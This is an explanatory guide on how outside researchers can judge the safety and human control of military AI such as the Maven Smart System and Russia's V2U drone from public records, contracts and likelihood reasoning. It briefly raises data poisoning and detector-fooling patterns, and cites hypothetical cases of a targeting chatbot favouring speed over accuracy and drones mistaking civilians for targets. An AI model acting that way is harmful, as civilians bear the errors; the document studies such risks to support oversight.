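# How Outside Researchers Can Assess the Safety of Military AI Without Classified Access

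## Military AI, its safety, and what secrecy hides

Military AI is software that armed forces use in weapons, targeting, intelligence or planning, and that either learns from data or acts without step-by-step instruction. It is in daily use. American officers used an AI platform to choose targets in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. Russia and Ukraine fly drones that recognise targets with onboard software. More than half of the Pentagon's three million personnel have used commercial chatbots on an official portal.

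Officials tell the public that these systems work and that people supervise them. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, promised in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", in a briefing that Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* replayed in August. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war and called all of them legitimate military targets. Both statements may be true, but checking them would require the software's error rates, the time each reviewer spent on a target and the number of recommendations that reviewers rejected. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a study for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, found that the Pentagon often hides even basic facts about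 the effectiveness and safety of its AI from Congress and the public. Journalists, academics and campaign groups try to judge the systems from whatever information they can lawfully obtain.

### Three kinds of system now in service

A decision-support system proposes, ranks or summarises options for a person who decides. The best-known one is Maven, which the US Defense Department started in 2017 as a pilot project with Palantir, Google and other companies to develop software that could pick out people and objects in drone footage and satellite images. Toh and Ayoub write that the military has since used Maven's tools to identify targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine. The programme led to the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir builds. It combines on one screen the information commanders used to read off eight or nine separate systems. Maven's sources now include phone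 locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors.

The platform spread quickly during the Iran war. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that a senior official put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps then opened the platform to all of its commands.

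An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Whether any army regularly uses one is disputed, and the dispute is largely about a Russian attack drone, the V2U. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Ukrainian specialists who took apart intercepted V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no parts that would let an operator steer the drone. The drones had also kept flying and picking targets where jamming blocks outside signals.

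An earlier Ukrainian account differs somewhat. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate published a description of the V2U. Drawing on it, Kohanets of the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media reported that the drone chooses targets itself but that operators can also take manual control through a link that uses a Ukrainian mobile SIM card. Russia may have changed the design between batches, since CSIS notes that it keeps revising the weapon. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) covered the same release with the caution "If these reports are true", which was fair because Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons.

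Most drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) describes semi-autonomous drones that use AI to recognise a target, navigate or guide themselves onto it, and writes that completely autonomous drones do not yet fill the battlefield. Many newer systems switch to autonomous functions when the enemy jams them, according to an Associated Press story carried by NDTV. A pilot can therefore control a drone for the whole of one flight but not for the last stretch of another.

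Headquarters staff use general language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, mostly for office work. The Pentagon opened a portal called GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and added ChatGPT and Grok in August 2026. By September, 1.7 million people had used it, about half a million of them nearly every day, according to an official quoted by Harper (2026) in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*. Within two days, Graham (2026) reported a higher figure from a senior official in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the total, so one figure was out of date or the two officials were counting different things. The office work also matters for oversight. In *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, Hale (2026) found officials recommending the portal for documents that legislators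 rely on.

These categories overlap in practice. In late 2024 the military connected Claude, Anthropic's language model, to the Maven Smart System. Toh and Ayoub describe a project in which an OpenAI model would turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for a drone swarm, making chatbot technology the interface to a weapon.

### From detection to strike

Klare describes how Maven worked in the Iran war. A strike, including the human steps, runs roughly as follows.

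1. **Collection.** Satellites, drones, radars and listening posts gather raw data.
2. **Detection.** AI enters here. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like, say, a missile battery. Language models can translate and summarise intercepted conversations.
3. **Fusion.** Maven combines the detections and other reports into a single map of enemy and friendly positions.
4. **Listing and ranking.** A commander asks for targets of a given type, such as radar stations or senior officers. The software draws up the list and ranks it by strategic importance.
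5. **Matching.** The software names the friendly unit best placed to strike, and proposes a direction of attack and a munition.
6. **Approval.** An officer reviews the target and orders the strike or refuses it. The decision is human, though much of what the officer sees has come through steps 2 to 5.
7. **Strike.** A crew or a guided weapon carries out the attack. An autonomous weapon performs detection, selection and attack by itself, with no approval in between.
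8. **Damage assessment.** AI enters again: the software reads the damage reports and produces a new target list within minutes.

Much of this comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, speaking at a Palantir conference. He is a good source for what the platform is meant to do, but he was speaking as a satisfied customer at the supplier's own event, so his remarks are poor evidence of how well it works.

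The order of the steps matters because errors in one step carry over into later ones. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told Democracy Now! that targeting relies on a chain of algorithms, each passing its flaws to the next. If four steps are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four are right only 81% of the time (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81). Khlaaf's example came from an Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military, whose language software misread an Arabic word for a payment as "payload" and so put people on a target list. Someone caught that error, but the officer at step 6 can catch one like it only by comparing the software's version with another source, such as the original recording.

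Striking 13,000 targets in 38 days works out to about 340 a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on a single target, because many officers can work in parallel and planners may have prepared part of the list before the war. Maven also may not have proposed all 13,000. Stanley credited the platform with helping to strike them, which could mean anything from finding a target to displaying it on a map.

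### Reliability, human control and automation bias

Reliability is how often a system does what it should under stated conditions. Software that finds nine in ten tanks in open desert might find far fewer in a snowbound town, so an accuracy figure is close to useless without the conditions under which it was measured. Human control means that a person has the information, time and authority to understand, refuse or stop an action by the system. A person who lacks any of these three does not have control, even if they are present while the system operates.

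How reliable a military AI system is and how much control humans have over it are separate questions. Suppose a program marks vehicles in drone video as missile launchers. In one headquarters, 98 of every 100 vehicles it marks are launchers, but the duty officer sees only a red box on a map and has ten seconds to approve each strike. The program is reliable, but the officer has no real control over it because nothing on the screen shows which two are wrong. In another headquarters, only 60 of every 100 are launchers, but an analyst has an hour, watches the original video, can send a second drone to look and can refuse a strike without asking anyone. Human control is strong there, although the program is unreliable. The second headquarters may well hit fewer wrong vehicles, but it will also lose launchers that drive off during the hour. An official who is asked about accuracy therefore doesn't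 answer the question by saying that a human decides.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, can weaken human control even when an officer still has to click "approve". Khlaaf argues that for this reason the line between decision support and autonomous weapons is superficial in practice, and a Chatham House researcher quoted by Klare fears that approval could become a formality. Khlaaf's argument goes a little too far, because a person who approves strikes can at least refuse one and can answer for the decision afterwards, whereas an autonomous weapon has nobody to do this at the moment of attack. Researchers could measure how often Maven's users approve targets unchecked only from the platform's own logs or by closely observing its users. Until someone publishes such a count, the worry is an informed expectation.

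The pressure on reviewers is likely to grow. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, says in AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) that Ukraine keeps a human in the loop on combat decisions. Tsvok also expects AI systems to become faster than people eventually, at which point the human would slow the decision down.

### What keeps the evidence out of reach

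Classification is the most obvious obstacle. Toh and Ayoub write that the Pentagon's inventories of its AI systems are secret and that agencies with intelligence missions may hide their AI spending too, although the Pentagon reportedly had more than 800 unclassified AI projects by 2023. Information is not always classified because someone judged it dangerous to release. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a Pentagon memo that blames outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" and calls them a danger to the department's own mission. Some material presumably stays classified because nobody has got round to releasing it.

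A company that owns a system's code and performance data can also resist handing them over. Toh and Ayoub question whether the Pentagon itself has the data it would need to monitor the systems it buys. Where the Pentagon lacks that data, declassification would not make it available to outside researchers.

Sometimes the record does not exist. If a targeting platform keeps no log of which targets the software proposed and which a person added, no information request or court order can produce one. Khlaaf raised this problem about the strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, where outsiders could not tell whether AI had made a recommendation. Public records can also disappear. The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in autumn 2026, and its redesigned website now names only two officials. In *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered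 rebrand*, Vincent (2026) asked who directs the Maven Smart System, and spokespersons would not confirm a name. The executive order behind the rebrand also makes federal agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so searches for the old term will miss some new documents.

Software also changes after testing. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over whether the company could bar the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September 2026 the department was close to moving all classified AI work to other suppliers' models on a fast-tracked schedule. A careful test of Maven with Claude would reveal little about Maven with a different model. Outside researchers can easily miss the change because the name on the contract stays the same.

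Even with full access, a cleared insider is not much better able than a journalist to understand how a deep neural network reaches its outputs. These layered statistical models are behind most current AI, and *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, explains that people cannot follow their calculations. Engineers can build and study a simpler model that imitates the original, but it is only an approximation.

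### Who does the looking

An outside researcher is anyone who assesses a system without a security clearance or privileged access to it. Outside researchers include trade reporters who question spokespersons, lawyers who read procurement data, and engineers such as Khlaaf, who worked on safety in nuclear defence and aviation before spending time at OpenAI. The AI Now Institute worked with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, on *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual guide to AI in war made jointly by AI specialists, conflict researchers and storytellers. For its report on Russian drones, CSIS used official strategies, leaders' public statements, more than 150 Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, but no classified material.

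Auditors and legislators have powers that outside researchers lack. A government auditor with the right clearance can demand documents and question a programme's staff, and members of Congress can attend secret briefings and withhold money. Their access has limits, as Toh and Ayoub's findings about Congress show, and they cannot publish all that they learn. Outside researchers cannot compel anyone to answer, but they choose their own questions and may publish everything they find. They can usually establish only that a test has left no public trace, whereas an auditor may be able to establish that it never took place.

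### The case for secrecy and the case for scrutiny

Armed forces have a serious reason for secrecy. An opponent who knows how a system works can look for ways to break it. Marijan warns that an enemy could poison the data from which the software learns, interfere with its operation or catch up with the technology. Once Ukrainian intelligence knew that the V2U drone navigated by matching its camera view against stored photographs of the terrain, and that its manual link used a local SIM card, Ukraine had two things to attack. Error reports can be as useful to an enemy as blueprints, because an enemy who knows the conditions in which a detector fails can use them to hide from it.

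One reason to scrutinize military AI is that untested claims can hurt the army that believes them. Toh and Ayoub cite autonomous drones from American start-ups that broke down in Ukraine and failed under fairly basic jamming, and an Army contract for AI headsets, worth up to $22 billion, that produced no effective prototype. They also report that the Pentagon has sharply cut its own testing of major weapons and its assessment of risks to civilians, which leaves fewer insiders to find faults. Secrecy also weakens the critics' case. In the Democracy Now! interview, Khlaaf put the baseline reliability of such systems at 30 to 60% without naming a system or a test, and the public can't check either that figure or the Pentagon's assurances. Marijan argues that some openness between states builds confidence and lets civil society groups monitor whether governments keep their agreements.

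Marijan expects militaries to accept what she calls internal transparency, meaning that their own operators understand a system, but to resist external transparency. She considers independent audits unlikely. Militaries have a strong argument for keeping source code, training data and lists of known weaknesses secret, but their secrecy extends further than that argument justifies. It is hard to see what an enemy gains from the name of Maven's director, or from the rule on how long an officer must look at a target before approving it. Overall error rates are a harder case, because publishing them would help citizens judge whether an official's confidence has any basis, but would also give an opponent some idea of how many decoys are worth building. Some states already disclose how many nuclear delivery systems they have and roughly how many warheads, even though these weapons are far more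 sensitive than a target list.

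## Turning a safety question into claims that public evidence can test

Asking whether a military AI system is safe raises several questions, and public records can settle only some of them. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a programme's staff start from one broad claim, that the system will do its job within a defined scope and without unacceptable risks. The staff then split this into smaller claims and gather evidence for each. Most of the paper's authors work in the Pentagon's AI office, and their method assumes that the people making the argument can examine the system. Outside researchers usually can't, so they first have to establish whether the system exists.

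### Six claims, from existence to control

The table sets out six claims, roughly in order of difficulty, with the kinds of evidence that would count for and against each.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The system exists | Photographs, wreckage, a public demonstration | Proof that the supposed photographs show a mock-up or another product |
| An armed force bought it | A signed contract, payment records | A cancelled award, a budget line that Congress struck out |
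| It is in service | User counts, training courses, units that name it | Late deliveries, units still working with the older system |
| Forces used it in a given operation | An official statement naming both system and operation, operators' testimony, wreckage at the site | Proof that the unit involved did not have it on that date |
| It performs at a stated level | Test results with their conditions, consistent results in the field | Worse results under the same conditions, a pattern of field errors |
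| People control it | Logs of review times and refusals, screen designs, orders that give someone power to stop it | Approvals faster than anyone could read the screen, reviewers with no authority to refuse |

Each claim about a system needs its own evidence, as the public information about the Maven Smart System illustrates. The Pentagon has demonstrated the platform in public, which is enough to show that it exists. Showing that the Pentagon bought it takes more care. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025. But that contract was for the wider Maven programme, and the Pentagon added work on the Smart System to it only in the autumn, so that summer the contract was not evidence that the Pentagon had bought the platform. The ceiling is also the most the Pentagon may spend under the contract,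 and actual spending can be far lower.

User numbers are good evidence that the platform is in service, but they don't show that it was used in a particular operation. US Central Command said its forces were using a range of AI tools to manage data for the campaign in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). This is strong evidence that AI played some part in the campaign and weaker evidence that Maven did. It doesn't show that software proposed any given target.

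On performance, CSIS quotes an assessment that, in Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a 2003 Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. This result is about speed and staffing, and doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. Tech Brew reports a figure that measures correctness more directly, though only for one task. In US military testing as of 2024, Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects, compared with 84% for human analysts.

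A good test result can stop holding once conditions change. Kwik (2025), in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, imagines a chatbot that advises officers on targets and has passed all its tests. Officers under pressure begin to type urgent requests, and the urgent wording leads the model to put speed before accuracy. A month later, a campaign group reports that many of the approved targets were civilian. The mechanism is plausible, and the hypothetical case shows how outsiders could overturn a performance claim that the army's own testers had accepted in good faith. A performance claim should therefore specify the software version, the date and the conditions of use.

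The public record on Iran contains little evidence on the sixth claim beyond official assurances. Klare writes that officers "supposedly" review every target, and RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a 2026 commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the degree of human oversight "remains unclear".

The order of the claims is only a guide. For instance, a force can use a borrowed prototype in combat without buying it. The early claims are easy to prove and hard to refute, because one photograph can establish that a system exists, but finding none may only mean that the system was kept secret. Claims about human control are often hard to prove and easy to refute. Admiral Cooper promised that humans will "always" make the final decision on what to shoot. A researcher would need evidence about every strike to prove that, but could refute it with one well-documented exception.

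### How far a piece of evidence should move a belief

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To use it, a researcher states the odds on the claim before seeing the evidence and multiplies:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that an army did or did not use a certain drone in a battle, so the odds are 1:1. A newspaper then reports that the army used it. The researcher judges that such a report would appear 60% of the time if the claim were true and 20% if it were false. The ratio of these is 3, which multiplies the odds to 3:1, or a probability of 75%. If a second newspaper reports the same thing from its own witness, and the ratio is again 3, the odds become 9:1, or 90%.

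If the second newspaper rewrote the first one's article, the odds stay at 3:1. The copy would have appeared whether or not the original witness was right, so its own ratio is 1. The two 2025 articles about Russia's V2U drone count as one source because both drew on a single release from Ukrainian military intelligence. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), a manual by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, lists circular reporting among the problems that can undermine online evidence. It instructs investigators to trace each item to its original source and to ask who pays that source and which side it belongs to.

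Shared origins are not always this easy to see. Palantir claims that the number of Maven users doubles every six months. At that rate, the 20,000 users reported for May 2025 would have grown to about 50,000 by January 2026, and a senior Pentagon official later gave that same number. The official's figure adds little support to Palantir's claim, because the company and the Pentagon presumably count the same user accounts.

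The same document can have different likelihood ratios for different claims. A signed contract might be 50 times more probable if an army bought a system than if it did not. For the claim that the system is reliable, the ratio is close to 1, because armies sign contracts for both reliable and unreliable systems, usually before they know which they are getting. The US Army's contract for AI headsets was evidence of a purchase, but the project never produced an effective prototype.

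A refusal to comment can also be given a likelihood ratio. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran. Suppose the Pentagon would publish good results 30% of the time and bad results 10% of the time. The probability of silence is then 70% if the results are good and 90% if they are bad. That gives a ratio of about 0.78 for "good", which would lower the probability of good results from 50% to 44%. A researcher who treats "no comment" as an admission greatly overrates it. Al-Monitor also wrote that one could assume Maven had played a central role, but even a sensible assumption isn't new evidence.

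People also tend to overrate the pace of the bombing as evidence. RUSI describes 1,000 targets in a day as something humans could not achieve alone, and CSIS calls it ten times what was possible before the Maven Smart System. Yet Cooper, as Bloomberg reported, put the assault at nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, which American planners mounted without Maven. CSIS and Cooper may be counting different things. If Cooper's comparison is more accurate, a large, well-prepared force could have reached much of that pace without AI, and the number of targets alone is weak evidence about whether software chose them.

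A high ratio doesn't always make a claim probable. If the odds start at 1:9, a probability of 10%, a report with a ratio of 3 raises them only to 1:3, or 25%, so the claim is still probably false. The ratio also depends on which alternative the researcher compares the claim with. Fenton, Jamieson and colleagues (2020) warn in *On the limitations of probabilistic claims about the probative value*, a paper on DNA evidence, that a high ratio may still fail to support the prosecution's hypothesis. For example, a photograph of Maven on a screen in a wartime headquarters is far more probable if the staff used Maven to pick targets than if the headquarters had no Maven at all. But the photograph is about equally probable if they used Maven only to track their own troops, so it doesn't help a researcher choose between those two explanations.

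Outside researchers have to judge these probabilities themselves because no tables list them, and two careful people may reach 2 and 5 for the same article. Writing the probabilities down helps in practice mainly because other people can see which number they disagree with.

### Signs of human control

Human control depends on information, time and authority, and somebody with access to a system could count or observe five signs of it:

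- the time a reviewer spends on each decision
- the share of the software's proposals that reviewers refuse
- the information on the reviewer's screen, such as the original video and the age of the intelligence, or only a box on a map
- the number of reviewers, and whether each forms a separate judgement or just countersigns
- the power to stop an attack, including who holds it, until what moment, and whether it depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

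None of these means much alone. A refusal rate, for example, has to be read alongside the software's precision, which is the share of the items it flags that are flagged correctly. Suppose reviewers refuse 2% of proposals. If the software is almost always right, that rate may be reasonable. But if its precision is 90%, 100 of every 1,000 proposals are wrong and the reviewers refuse only 20. Even if every refusal is justified, 80 wrong targets get through.

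Reviewers can also do more than approve or refuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight that uses air-traffic control as its example, describes controllers who can accept a recommendation, override it, modify it, ask someone else to verify it, switch off part of the system or escalate the problem. If an army reports only approvals and refusals, its reports don't show whether the approvals involved a good deal of useful checking or none.

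Some researchers combine such signs into a score. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) rates how well a state understands a weapon and can predict it, override it, intervene in time and audit it afterwards. A weapon gets 0 for override if nobody can abort it, 0.5 if the abort depends on a channel that may fail, and 1 if a designated operator can always abort. Override carries the largest weight, 0.30, though the paper acknowledges that no published study supports its exact weights. The criteria are useful as a list of questions, but it is better to report each sign separately than to rely on the total. If the weights add up to 1, a weapon that nobody can stop could still score 0.70.

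Besides time and authority, reviewers need to know how the software tends to fail. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) includes awareness of a system's limits in what it calls meaningful human deliberation, and says poor training and badly designed screens cause misplaced trust. Training manuals and screenshots, which occasionally become public, are therefore evidence about control even when the logs stay secret.

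One serious objection is that all this measures the wrong thing. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) argues that direct human control of each action gives up the speed that makes armies want AI, and that people should instead exercise judgement through the orders for a mission. This must be right in some cases, since no one can approve each shot at a volley of incoming rockets. Researchers would still need evidence, but they would look for the limits that a commander set on area, duration and type of target, and for who could call the mission off. A government that has promised human decisions on every target has committed itself to the stricter standard.

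### Dividing reviewers' time by targets

When the logs are secret, a simple division can sometimes put a limit on the time per decision. Suppose an air force strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and has 50 reviewers in all, each of whom works one 12-hour shift. Together they have

50 × 12 × 60 = 36,000 person-minutes,

which is at most 36 person-minutes per target. The true figure must be lower, because reviewers eat, attend briefings and look at proposals that they then refuse. If two people check every target, each has 18 minutes at best.

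The calculation misleads badly if planners prepared the targets months earlier. The first day of the war in Iran is an example. In the Department of War's transcript of a 2 March 2026 briefing, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, General Dan Caine said that American forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. He also described "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, and mentioned hundreds of pre-planned ones. If 800 of the 1,000 targets in the invented example came from old files and needed only a five-minute check on the day, those checks would take 4,000 person-minutes and leave 32,000 for the other 200 targets, or 160 minutes each. The average can also mislead in the other direction, because it could still be 36 minutes if a hundred fleeting targets got only one minute each.

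Long preparation doesn't guarantee careful review, either. RUSI suggests that faulty historical data led to the strike on the school in Minab. For a target from an old file, when someone last checked what was in the building matters more than how long planners spent on the target years ago.

The division becomes more informative later in a war, once the list of prepared targets has run down. Al-Monitor cites a CSIS estimate that after three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. The 50 hypothetical reviewers would then have between 72 and 120 person-minutes for each target. Outsiders don't know the real number of reviewers, but they can calculate how many an official's claim implies. If an official says that two people each spent an hour on every one of 1,000 targets that day, the reviews would have taken 120,000 person-minutes, or about 167 reviewers on 12-hour shifts. A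 reporter can ask whether the headquarters had that many.

### Grading, preserving and publishing findings

Forensic scientists report uncertain findings in ways that transfer fairly well to military AI. *Communicating uncertainty*, from LRCFS, a forensic research centre in Dundee, lists three options: a single ratio, a range such as 10 to 100, or an equivalent phrase. SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA analysis, recommends a scale of phrases from limited through moderate and strong to very strong support. For military AI, a range or a phrase is usually more honest than a single number.

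Researchers need to state the strength of the evidence separately from their confidence in the claim. Guidance reproduced by NIST, the US standards institute, tells forensic examiners to assess their findings and leave judgment of the competing propositions to the court. Outside researchers must usually give a conclusion as well, because no court will do it for them. Readers who started from different odds can adjust that conclusion only if they can also see how strong the evidence is. Each of the six claims also needs its own grade. As of late 2026, it is close to certain that the Maven Smart System exists, has been purchased and is in service, and very likely that it was used in the Iran campaign. How well it performed in that campaign and whether humans kept control remain open questions.

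Grades can also record how thoroughly a finding has been checked. Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) separates "researched" incidents, for which staff have collected every public source they can find on an alleged strike, from "assessed" ones. Assessed incidents have been through at least three rounds of review and have a casualty range and a judgement of how likely it is that the named force was responsible.

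Evidence has to survive long enough for someone else to check it. The Pentagon's AI office recently cut the names on its website to two, and a researcher who had not saved the old pages would struggle to prove who was on them. OHCHR describes a procedure for online material, which in outline runs:

1. Write down the question and several competing explanations before searching, and log the search terms that lead to relevant material.
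2. Save the web address, the page's source code and a dated image of the whole page. These three are the minimum for use in court. Save embedded videos, images and their metadata too.
3. Compute a hash value, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It proves that the file is the same as on the day of capture, though not that its content was true.
4. Keep an untouched original and analyse a copy. Information technology experts advise at least three copies on two types of storage, with one in a different place.
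5. Record everyone who handles the file, and when. Lawyers call this record the chain of custody.
6. Check the source, the file and the content separately, then see whether they fit together.
7. Publish the method, the gaps and any evidence that points the other way.

OHCHR issued the final edition of the protocol in 2022. It is meant for investigators of war crimes and human rights abuses, and a trade reporter on deadline won't follow all of it. But steps 2 and 3 take a few minutes and can be done only while the page is still online.

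Before publication, researchers should give the people and organisations they criticise a chance to answer, which journalists call the right of reply. They send the armed force and the supplier each specific allegation, allow a reasonable time and publish the substance of the answer. It is wise to archive the relevant pages first, in case the enquiry prompts someone to edit them, and to leave out anything that could identify a confidential source. Narrow questions work better than broad ones such as "Is Maven safe?", which tend to get slogans in reply. The force or supplier can answer "Does the platform record which targets the software proposed?" without revealing a target, and a clear yes or no would be evidence.

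Some findings should stay partly unpublished. OHCHR tells investigators to leave out details that could endanger witnesses or communities and to explain any redaction. It also warns of a mosaic effect, in which a reader can identify someone by combining pieces of data that look harmless separately. Airwars shares its unfinished incident pages only with known users, who agree not to circulate them publicly. Publishing details about military AI could also help an attacker. Before including a detail, researchers can ask whether readers need it to judge the finding and how much an enemy could do with it. If a researcher discovers a paint pattern that hides tanks from a detector, the public needs to know that the detector is easy to fool but doesn't need the pattern, which the researcher can send privately to the army and the manufacturer.

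Another of Kwik's hypothetical cases leads to a different conclusion. In it, autonomous drones mistake people in a region's traditional dress for targets when they see the clothing's pattern from a certain angle. An enemy might learn something from a report of this flaw, but the people who wear those clothes need the warning more, in enough detail to act on it.

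## Tracing contracts and suppliers

A military that buys software usually has to invite bids, sign a contract and pay, and each step can leave a public record. Outside researchers use these records to find out who supplies a military AI system and, occasionally, what the supplier had to prove about it.

### From a programme name to a supplier

A search usually runs in this order:

1. **Names.** List the programme's official name, its older names, its codenames and the office that runs it. Contracts for Maven carried codenames such as Pavement and Kubera, so a search for "Maven" alone could miss them.
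2. **Notices.** Find the invitation to bid and any earlier request for information. Download the attachments at once, because they may include the statement of work, which sets out what the supplier must do.
3. **Award.** Record the contract number, the winner, the buying office, the dates, the ceiling and the amount obligated, meaning the money the government has legally committed so far.
4. **Modifications.** Read every amendment in date order. An amendment can add money, extend the work or bring in a new product, as when the Pentagon added the Maven Smart System to an existing Palantir contract.
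5. **Subcontractors and resellers.** Look up the subcontract reports, and check whether the winner makes the product or only sells it.
6. **Outside matches.** Compare the results with company filings, job advertisements and export records.

In Pavement's contract number, W911QX20C0019, the first six characters identify the buying office, 20 is the fiscal year and C means a stand-alone contract. An F in place of the C would mean an order under an existing contract, so there would also be a parent contract to find.

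Step 6 often produces only hints. Suppose a small company wins a vaguely titled Army contract and a month later advertises for engineers with security clearances to label drone video. The advertisement makes it more likely that the contract concerns drone video, but the company may be hiring for another customer. A listed company's filings can be firmer evidence, because it must tell investors about its important business.

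Some researchers start from the suppliers instead. *Reports of a Silicon Valley/Military Divide Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (Poulson, 2020) ranks technology companies as suppliers to the military, police and diplomats, using all public US federal contract and subcontract data from four and a half years. *When algorithms go to war*, which Privacy International wrote with the Dutch peace organisation PAX, surveys the military contracts of companies such as Nvidia, Cisco and IBM. This approach can show how far armed forces depend on a company, but it provides little information about any one system.

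### What the American databases show and miss

Two public websites hold most of the American records. SAM.gov, the government's contracting portal, has invitations to bid, award notices and searchable data on signed contracts. A contract's page on USAspending.gov lists the recipient, the amount obligated, the potential total if the government exercises every option, the modifications and any reported subcontracts. Neither site normally includes the contract itself. A researcher who wants the text has to request it under the Freedom of Information Act, and the agency may black out trade secrets and classified passages.

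The Pentagon's contract data also becomes public only after 90 days. An award made in the first week of the Iran war would not have appeared until well after the strikes, which lasted 38 days by the White House's count. The Pentagon's daily announcements of larger contracts partly fill this gap.

Other purchases remain hard to trace after the 90 days. The main contractor reports the companies it hires directly, but not their subcontractors. When an agency buys through a reseller, the database lists the reseller as the recipient, and the software's maker may appear only in a short description or not at all.

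Most procurement regulations don't apply to other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses to buy prototypes and sometimes to continue into production. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, warns that these agreements may provide less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. The Pentagon used them in 2025 for its deals with four leading AI companies. Some agreements go to a firm that manages a consortium, and the public record can then omit the company that writes the software.

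Classified awards may not appear in public contract records at all. Researchers can't fill the gap from a published list of AI systems either. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) point out in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* that the Pentagon is exempt from the rule requiring American agencies to publish one. GAO's auditors used a classified list of more than 200 AI activities to help choose their defence cases. But a budget line sometimes reveals a programme whose contracts are hidden.

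Armed forces may also acquire AI inside a new vehicle or as an upgrade to an old one, according to *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. One of GAO's cases was targeting software for the Army's planned XM-30 combat vehicle. A search of contract titles for "artificial intelligence" could easily miss it.

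### Google's part in Maven

In March 2018, The Intercept (2018) reported that Google worked on Maven through ECS Federal, a technology staffing company in Northern Virginia, an arrangement that obscured Google's role from the public. Jack Poulson, who runs the research group Tech Inquiry, later told Marketplace that the federal procurement records for this work do not mention Google.

A search of those records for Google's name in 2017 would have found nothing about Maven. That result would have been almost no evidence that Google had stayed out of the project (a likelihood ratio close to 1), because the search would also have found nothing if Google had worked through a partner.

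Leaked emails supplied better evidence, because staff writing to colleagues about their own deal had little reason to invent details. In emails The Intercept (2018) published that May, Google's government sales team wrote that the contract was "not direct with Google but through a partner (ECS)" and that its terms restricted press releases.

After months of employee protests, Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The following year, The Intercept (2019) obtained an executive's email that repeated the pledge but seemed to leave open whether Google would cut every tie with the project. Fortune (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google had agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The end of one contract is therefore poor evidence that a company has left military work for good.

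Knowing the supplier also revealed little about safety. A year after Google's role became public, The Intercept (2019) was still asking how often Maven's software raised false alarms and which 38 classes of object it had to detect. It then made a freedom-of-information request.

The public records became more useful once researchers knew to look for ECS. Tech Inquiry traced the company's Maven work to three main contracts, Kubera, Pavement and Avalanche. According to an entry in LittleSis, a database of links between powerful people and organisations, that research confirmed roles for Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, Palantir and the start-up Rebellion Defense. Clarifai contributed facial recognition, according to the same entry.

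About four months after Tech Inquiry published its findings, the Pentagon's inspector general listed the agreements that Maven had issued between September 2018 and February 2020. Tech Inquiry compared the two lists in March 2022. The inspector general gave three codenames for ECS contracts, Pavement, Kubera and Bronze, and the first two matched Tech Inquiry's findings. Avalanche could not be checked because it began after the period the official list covered. The match is strong evidence that the method works, since the inspector general had access to Maven's own files.

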